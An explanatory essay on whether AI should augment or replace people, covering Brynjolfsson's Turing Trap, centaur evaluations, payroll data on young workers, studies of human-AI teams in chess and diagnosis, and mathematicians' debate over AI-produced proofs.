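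The American tax system taxes work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Suppose a worker would accept $60,000 a year after tax, but taxes raise the cost of employing her to $85,000. Her employer will then replace her with a machine that costs $75,000 a year, even though the machine uses resources worth more than the $60,000 she would accept.

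Brynjolfsson would tax income from labor and capital more equally, support training, and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things that people can't do alone. He doesn't want to slow the technology down. He doubts that officials could identify augmenting technologies in advance, because most technologies both augment and automate work.

### Older plans for working with computers

The wish for machines that work with people is almost as old as AI research. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the partnership he wanted to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments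 into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

Licklider therefore proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely situations. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and do the rest of the clerical work. He contrasted this with systems whose designers had tried and failed to automate everything, leaving people to fill the gaps. He wrote that those people were there "more to help than to be helped".

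Unlike Brynjolfsson, Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before that, people and computers might work closely together for 15 years, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart planned a research programme around helping individuals understand and solve complex problems. In a later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted both faster and better understanding as augmentation. He therefore measured success by what a person could do with the machine.

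In 2012 French called for computers that interact with people instead of imitating them, for scientific rather than economic reasons. He wanted computers to find patterns people had missed, such as links between diseases and behaviour, and to discover and prove elegant new theorems. But a machine that doesn't imitate people won't necessarily complement them. If a machine proved theorems entirely by itself, French would be satisfied, but Brynjolfsson would still ask what was left for mathematicians to do.

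### Autonomous machines and centralised power

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes a broader political case against three features of the leading laboratories' plans: competition with people, autonomy (machines that work without human input) and centralisation.

They argue that the first two lead to the third. If developers judge a system by what it can do without people, they have a reason to spend more on the system and involve fewer people in building it. Their example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in one year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They estimate that this was roughly as much money per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975.

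The preferred alternative is technology that extends what people can do. Video calls, for instance, help people communicate without copying any human ability. Siddarth and colleagues also praise AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at this and medical researchers could use the results.

But DeepMind is one of the three laboratories they criticise for centralisation. AlphaFold shows that a few people at a rich company can build a machine that complements many others, and training a large model costs the same whether its users want it to replace people or assist them. Complementarity and decentralisation are therefore separate goals.

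They also suggest that a machine is a serious substitute for workers only when its performance is close to theirs, not when it is far better or far worse. One of their historical examples counts against this. Calculating machines were far better at arithmetic than the low-paid clerks known as "computers", and replaced them.

### Scoring a person and a machine together

Three years after Brynjolfsson proposed new benchmarks, *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) followed with a more specific proposal, centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They are named after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. The testers decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

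The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the score as

$$Y = f_i(K, L),$$

where $Y$ is the team's performance with model $i$, $K$ is the amount of computing and $L$ is the minutes of human time. Setting $K$ to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting $L$ to zero gives the machine's. Testers can then work out how much each gains from the other, and how much an extra minute of human time is worth.

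That last quantity matters most for Brynjolfsson's argument. Suppose testers try two models on the same task, with these scores out of 100:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Model B | 40 | 85 | 86 |

A ranking by team score would put Model B first. But the person adds 30 points to Model A's score and only 1 to Model B's, so an employer using Model B could dismiss the person with little loss in performance. A developer who wanted to top the ranking might therefore build a better substitute for the person. To reward complementarity, testers would have to rank models by how much the person adds. But a developer could then raise a model's rank by making it perform worse on its own, so reporting the full set of scores is safer than relying on any single ranking.

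*CentaurEval* (2025) provides real scores of this kind for programming tasks. Software developers working without AI solved 20 per cent of the tasks, AI alone solved almost none, and developers with AI solved 30 per cent. The designers chose tasks that AI couldn't do alone, so the result shows that such tasks exist but doesn't show how common they are. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that puts teams and models on one scale, reports one score for all 195 participants and another for the best 15. Some of the best 15 will have been lucky, so their score probably exaggerates what a skilled user can achieve.

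Tests with people are slow and expensive, so in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers test a model first alone, then with software that simulates a user, and finally, when it is nearly ready for release, with real people. They warn that simulated users probably don't get tired or show as many biases as real ones. They would also measure whether people learn anything and still feel in control, which a high team score doesn't guarantee.

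### Knitting frames and warehouses

Gonçalves doubts the distinction between automation and augmentation. In the nineteenth century, one person with a knitting frame could make far more cloth than a craftsman could by hand. The frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also took away several other workers' livelihoods. Gonçalves also questions Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation, Amazon, asking whether its subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. He says it is unclear whether its warehouse machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. Licklider had already described the second arrangement.

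Whether a helpful tool costs other people their jobs depends largely on demand. If each worker produces $a$ times as much as before and customers buy $q$ times as much, then

$$\frac{\text{workers needed now}}{\text{workers needed before}} = \frac{q}{a}.$$

If a frame lets each knitter make five times as much cloth and sales only double, the trade needs 40 per cent of its former workers. Employment of pilots rose because demand for flights grew faster than output per pilot. A centaur evaluation, which tests a person and an AI working together, measures something closer to output per worker and can't show how much sales will grow.

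Gonçalves is therefore right that one can't tell from a tool's effect on its user whether workers in general will gain. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that the distinction, though clear in economic theory, "can be trickier in practice". It is still usable if one specifies who gains and who loses, as with the frame, which complemented its operator but substituted for the other knitters.

Gonçalves also asks why critics blame a test from 1950 and not an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation. He notes that people often accept the automation of factory work but object when it reaches offices. Siddarth and colleagues answered a similar objection by arguing that companies which tune their systems to maximise clicks aren't simply pursuing profit, because clicks are a poor measure of it. They concluded that engineers' habits of thought matter too. Their point about clicks is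 fair, but it applies less well to wages, since a firm that cuts its wage bill usually increases its profit.

### Payroll evidence from 2025 and 2026

If Brynjolfsson is right, jobs should be disappearing mainly where people use AI to automate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported this pattern among young American workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and their revision (2026) extended the data to June 2026. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

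They found no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers in exposed occupations were therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19 \text{ per cent}$$

below where they would have been if they had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them.

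Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two uses of AI with data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude as automating or augmenting. Delegating a whole report to Claude is automating use, for example, and working through a draft with it is augmenting use. They compared more than 600 occupations, accounting for both kinds of use and the overall amount of use. The table gives the percentage difference in employment growth associated with one standard deviation more of each use. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

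| Age | Automating, early 2025 data | Augmenting, early 2025 data | Automating, later data | Augmenting, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −8.4* | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | −4.1* | −0.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4* |

Automating use was associated with clearly slower employment growth for young workers, as we would expect from Brynjolfsson's argument. Augmenting use was associated with slightly faster growth for older workers but no detectable difference for young ones, so these figures don't show that a shift towards augmentation would bring young workers' jobs back. Gonçalves's objection also applies to the classification, because a lawyer who works through a contract with Claude is augmenting her own work but may no longer need a trainee.

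#### Other explanations

Other researchers have proposed causes besides AI, including the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that higher rates didn't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. When they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. In the payroll data, allowing for remote work with a measure from Lambert and Schindler reduced the gap only to 15 points.

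Education makes a bigger difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. This is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

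Timing is also a problem, because exposed occupations were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. They had grown unusually fast early in the pandemic, and their later decline came to about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of that boom, but the other 17 took exposed occupations below their 2018 and 2019 position.

The greatest doubt is whether the payroll sample is representative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that they can't yet say how much of the pattern AI caused or how well it represents the whole economy.

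They also found that base pay had followed much the same trend in more exposed and less exposed occupations. Pay often adjusts slowly, and base pay leaves out bonuses, but a loss of bargaining power should eventually show up in base pay. So far the figures are evidence about who gets hired, which is only part of the Turing Trap.

### Did Turing's test cause it?

Even if AI is replacing young workers, Turing's test may not be responsible. Factory owners bought knitting frames long before Turing published his paper in 1950, and the wage bills and tax rules that Brynjolfsson describes would favour automation without it. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality since the 1970s. They trace that automation partly to an earlier generation of AI and robotics research, but hardly any of those machines could hold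 a conversation, as Turing's test requires.

A weaker claim is more plausible. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when a machine working alone beats people at it. This convention probably influences what researchers build, and Turing's game may have helped establish it. But nobody in this dispute has measured the convention's effect on how firms later used the machines.

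The payroll study offers some evidence on this point, because its data on automation and augmentation come from conversations with Claude. The same family of models automated work in some occupations and augmented it in others, so the goals of Anthropic's engineers can't explain the difference. It has to come from the tasks and from what users chose to do with the models. Those choices can also change without a new test. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic classed 47 per cent of tasks as augmenting in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026.

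## Do people and AI do better together? Chess, diagnosis and mathematics

Anthropic classes a task as augmenting based on how someone used Claude, not on whether the work improved. Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation is mainly about wealth and bargaining power. Whether a person and a machine also do better work together is a separate question.

"Better together" has two meanings. The team may beat the person working alone, or it may beat whichever of the two does better alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, writes the two gains as

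$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\},$$

where $P$ is the score of the human ($H$), the AI ($A$) or both together. If $\Delta_{\text{aug}}$ is positive, the AI has helped the person. If $\Delta_{\text{syn}}$ is positive, the team has beaten both of its members, which is complementarity in the strict sense. Many researchers call this synergy. A child with a calculator does long division better than a child without one, but no better than the calculator.

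If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, a hospital only needs to know whether she does better with AI than without it. If the hospital could also let the AI decide alone, it needs to know whether the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Neither comparison depends on whether the AI counts as part of the doctor's mind, as Otto's notebook may count as part of his.

### Knowing when to trust which

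Suppose a doctor and an AI look at the same 100 X-rays and say whether a bone is broken. The doctor is right about 80 and the AI about 90, and some of their mistakes overlap:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 16 | 4 |

They agree about 78 X-rays, including 4 that both get wrong, and disagree about the other 22. If the doctor sees the AI's answers and settles a share $q$ of the disagreements correctly, the team's score is

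$$74 + 22q.$$

If the doctor always trusts herself, the team scores 80. Tossing a coin would give 85 on average, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. Always trusting the AI would give 90, and perfect judgement would give 96. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 16 of the 22 disagreements correctly, or about 73 per cent.

The doctor can improve on the AI's score even though she is less accurate. If she overrules it on 8 X-rays where she feels sure, and is right on 5 of them, the team scores 90 + 5 − 3 = 92. If she instead overruled it on 8 of their disagreements picked at random, she would be right on only 2, and the team would score 86. Her overall accuracy matters less than her ability to recognise when the AI is wrong.

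The overlap between their mistakes limits what she can add. If she also misread all 10 of the X-rays that the AI misreads, the team could score at most 90, but if they never made the same mistake, it could reach 100. A rather inaccurate partner who makes different mistakes from the AI can therefore be more useful than an accurate one who makes the same ones.

### What hundreds of experiments found

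*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scoring systems, the paper expressed the differences between these scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

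On average, teams of people and AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the stronger partner working alone by 0.23. The table breaks down the second comparison.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creative tasks, such as writing a text | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

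The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can do. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

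The relative strength of the partners made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

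The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation may be enough. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. If they generally started from their own answer and moved part of the way towards the AI's, they would do worse than a stronger AI even if they were no worse than more skilled people at judging when to trust it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by counting how often people overruled the AI and how often they were right to do so.

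The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, and sometimes a partner scores higher partly through luck.

#### Newer models, similar averages

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. It used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had examined 15,495 records and included 420 papers. A model from a different company checked samples of their work. It agreed with 83 per cent of the agents' decisions on whether to include a paper after reading it in full, and found no errors in the numbers it checked from 30 papers.

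Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 when the most unusual experiments are left out. So there is no clear sign that teams have become worse, or that better models have made them outperform both people and AI working alone.

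Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did alone, so most recent research on people working with AI can't show whether the person added anything. Because the experiments had to be peer reviewed, many of them also used models that are now out of date.

Teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the work. In the X-ray example, the doctor would examine the patient and the AI would read the image, so nobody would have to choose between two readings. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over the person alone, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for new experiments, because they compared many features at once and experiments that shared one feature often shared others.

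### Does a human still help a chess engine?

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which people and computers played as partners. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov tried it in León, Spain, in 1998, each using a PC running chess software during their games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

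Six games are very few, but the result is what we would expect if the computer helped the weaker player more. No computer played alone in the match, so we can't tell whether either man was improving on his software.

A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 came closer to testing this, because people, computers and teams could all enter. According to Kasparov, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament. They didn't understand chess as well as a grandmaster, but they were skilled at getting their computers to analyse the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers mattered more than the strength of either the player or the machine.

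*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and chess programs outperformed both the best people and the best machines in the freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. This was complementarity in the strict sense, even though the programs were already stronger than their human partners.

#### Correspondence chess since then

Chess engines have improved greatly since 2005. Correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move and use engines freely, is the best place to look for any contribution humans still make. According to CCLA, a correspondence chess league, draws rose from 75 per cent of games in the 25th world championship final to 93 per cent in the 30th, which ended in 2019.

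The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final in 2022 with two wins and fourteen draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one of the two opponents he beat had apparently entered a move incorrectly, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from such cases, there was one ordinary win in 120 games in the final. Ten players shared the title in the next final.

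Edwards insists that people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he writes that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) gives an example from before the newest engines. Engines gave the highest rating to a line that would have left him a pawn ahead, but his opponent could then have blocked the position and drawn. Edwards looked further ahead than the engines could, chose a different endgame and won.

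He had less success in the final. Against the Russian player Sergey Osipov, he planned to lure a pawn forward in several steps, and one step took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. Edwards tried another route and drew anyway. He writes that the neural-network engines of the previous two years had changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring of this kind may be people's main remaining hope.

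Chess may well be a draw when both sides play well, so two players who each improved on their engines could still draw every game. The draws therefore don't prove that people add nothing. Edwards's account is evidence that he had ideas that his engines didn't produce, but no engine played the final alone, so nobody knows how one would have done. There is now little evidence that people and engines play better chess together, though there was good evidence in 2005.

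Shoresh found that human-like moves may still improve on an engine's in principle. He simulated teams of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and Maia, a program that imitates human players. Choosing well between the two programs' moves in each position could make the team much stronger. But a neural network that learned to make these choices did better than a chess expert, so a person may not be the best judge of when to use the human-like moves.

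People can also contribute by working on the engine instead of the moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites research on tournaments for people, for engines and for teams. Once strong engines took part in the decisions, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, and skill at choosing and tuning engines became important. The amateurs of 2005 were early examples of people with this skill.

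### Doctors with and without a language model

In a randomised trial published in 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, or about 90.

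Access to the model therefore hardly helped the doctors, who remained about 14 points behind it. They may not have obtained its best answers, for example because they asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. Or they may have seen its best answers and preferred their own. Vaccaro and colleagues list this second mistake, relying too little on AI, as a common problem in teams of people and AI, along with relying on it too much.

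A smaller study suggests that doctors do use a model's suggestions when they see them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a language model's output. Their scores improved significantly, mostly because of the model's list of candidate diagnoses. Specialists did better than less experienced doctors at first, but with the model's help the difference was no longer significant. This result resembles Kasparov's match in León. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the doctors saw the same cases twice, and with only seven doctors at each level of experience, it could have missed a remaining difference.

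The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment that compared several formats. Doctors who saw the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either difference could be due to chance, but the choice of format had a large effect overall.

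Language models have also helped doctors decide what to do next for a patient, a decision that often has no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial of 92 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources. This doesn't show that doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

The doctors in the trials of diagnosis and treatment worked from written cases, in which someone had already picked out the relevant symptoms and test results. Real patients forget symptoms, or mention the important one only as they are leaving. A model that scores 90 per cent on written cases can do one part of diagnosis, and a doctor might add much more by questioning and examining the patient than by checking the model's conclusion. But the models in these trials date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are much stronger.

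### As the machine improves

Suppose the hospital replaces its AI with one that reads 98 of the 100 X-rays correctly. The doctor is still right about 80, and both are wrong about one. They now disagree about 20 X-rays, and she is right about only one of those. If she overrules the AI three times and one of the three is the X-ray it got wrong, the team scores

$$98 + 1 - 2 = 97.$$

She has found the only mistake she could have corrected, but the team still does worse than the AI alone. With the old AI, perfect judgement could have added 6 points. With the new one, it can add only 1, while bad judgement can lose 19. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel", because almost every intervention that changes the result makes it worse.

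A person therefore tends to add less to a single decision as the machine improves, unless the person's knowledge improves too or the machine's remaining mistakes are easy to recognise. If an AI misread X-rays only when the image was upside down, for example, anyone could tell when not to rely on it. The person may also have information that the machine lacks, such as the patient's account of how they fell.

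Even when the person can no longer improve the AI's readings, someone has to decide what the AI is for. The score of 98 counts a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, so the hospital can't use the score alone to decide whether to prefer an AI that scores 95 but misses no fractures.

A single test also doesn't measure whether the doctor gradually loses the skill she needs to notice when the AI fails. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages don't cover such long-term effects.

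### Mathematics and the purpose of a proof

By September 2026, language models could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. That month, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because they see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They don't dispute that AI can solve such problems.

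For most of the history of mathematics, solving a famous problem was a good sign of new understanding, because people could rarely do so without new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. Teachers also give students problems mainly to develop their skills. If an AI produces the proof, mathematicians can have the answer without doing any of this work. The medallists fear that answers will arrive faster than people can absorb them, often in rushed announcements that don't properly credit earlier work. They also accept that AI could speed up study and understanding.

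The view that mathematics is for understanding is older than language models. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding". Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, gave the same aim when explaining why he helped write the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI by mathematicians. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worried that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

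#### Objections from other mathematicians

Mathematicians differ in how much they put understanding first. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps, to people who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they help. Gowers, who also won the medal, thinks this variety has been good for mathematics and doesn't want to tell a large group of colleagues that their temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medallist who didn't sign either, most enjoys solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He is also worried about the future of the field. An AI that solves the problems first threatens his aim even more directly than it threatens understanding.

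Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. He also compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took great ingenuity and which satellite navigation now does for everyone.

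The comparison works well when people want to use a theorem. An engineer who needs to know that a method always gives the right answer can rely on a computer-checked proof without understanding it, just as a sailor can rely on a satellite. The comparison works less well when people want to know why the theorem is true.

The other objection comes from M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He is right that AI companies didn't invent the confusion between solving problems and understanding them. But rewarding output does less harm when people have to learn something to produce it.

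#### What to measure instead

The dispute changes what $P$ should stand for in the two formulas. If $P$ is the number of problems solved, mathematicians can ask whether they still add anything to the AI, as chess players do. If $P$ is how much people understand, the AI working alone has no score, because even a machine that understood its own proof perfectly wouldn't have helped anyone else understand it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* makes the same point about human learning in general. One can compare how much people learn with and without AI, but can't meaningfully ask whether the team beats the machine. The gain in understanding from AI could be large if it explains proofs well, or negative if people stop working things out for themselves.

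Gowers gives the example of trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by looking for a reason why the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. He noticed that repeated differences of cubes, or of any other powers, always end in a constant. He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

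Those hours were worth nothing if we count only problems solved, and an AI that gave him a proof would have scored better. A later test of his knowledge of sequences would have measured some of what he gained. But no test can determine how much a student's understanding should count compared with a solved problem. Gowers and the medallists who signed the declaration agree about what AI can do and how much people learn from working on problems, but they answer that question differently. The answer is easier for an X-ray, because a patient with a broken wrist wants the fracture found, whether or not anyone learns from finding it.
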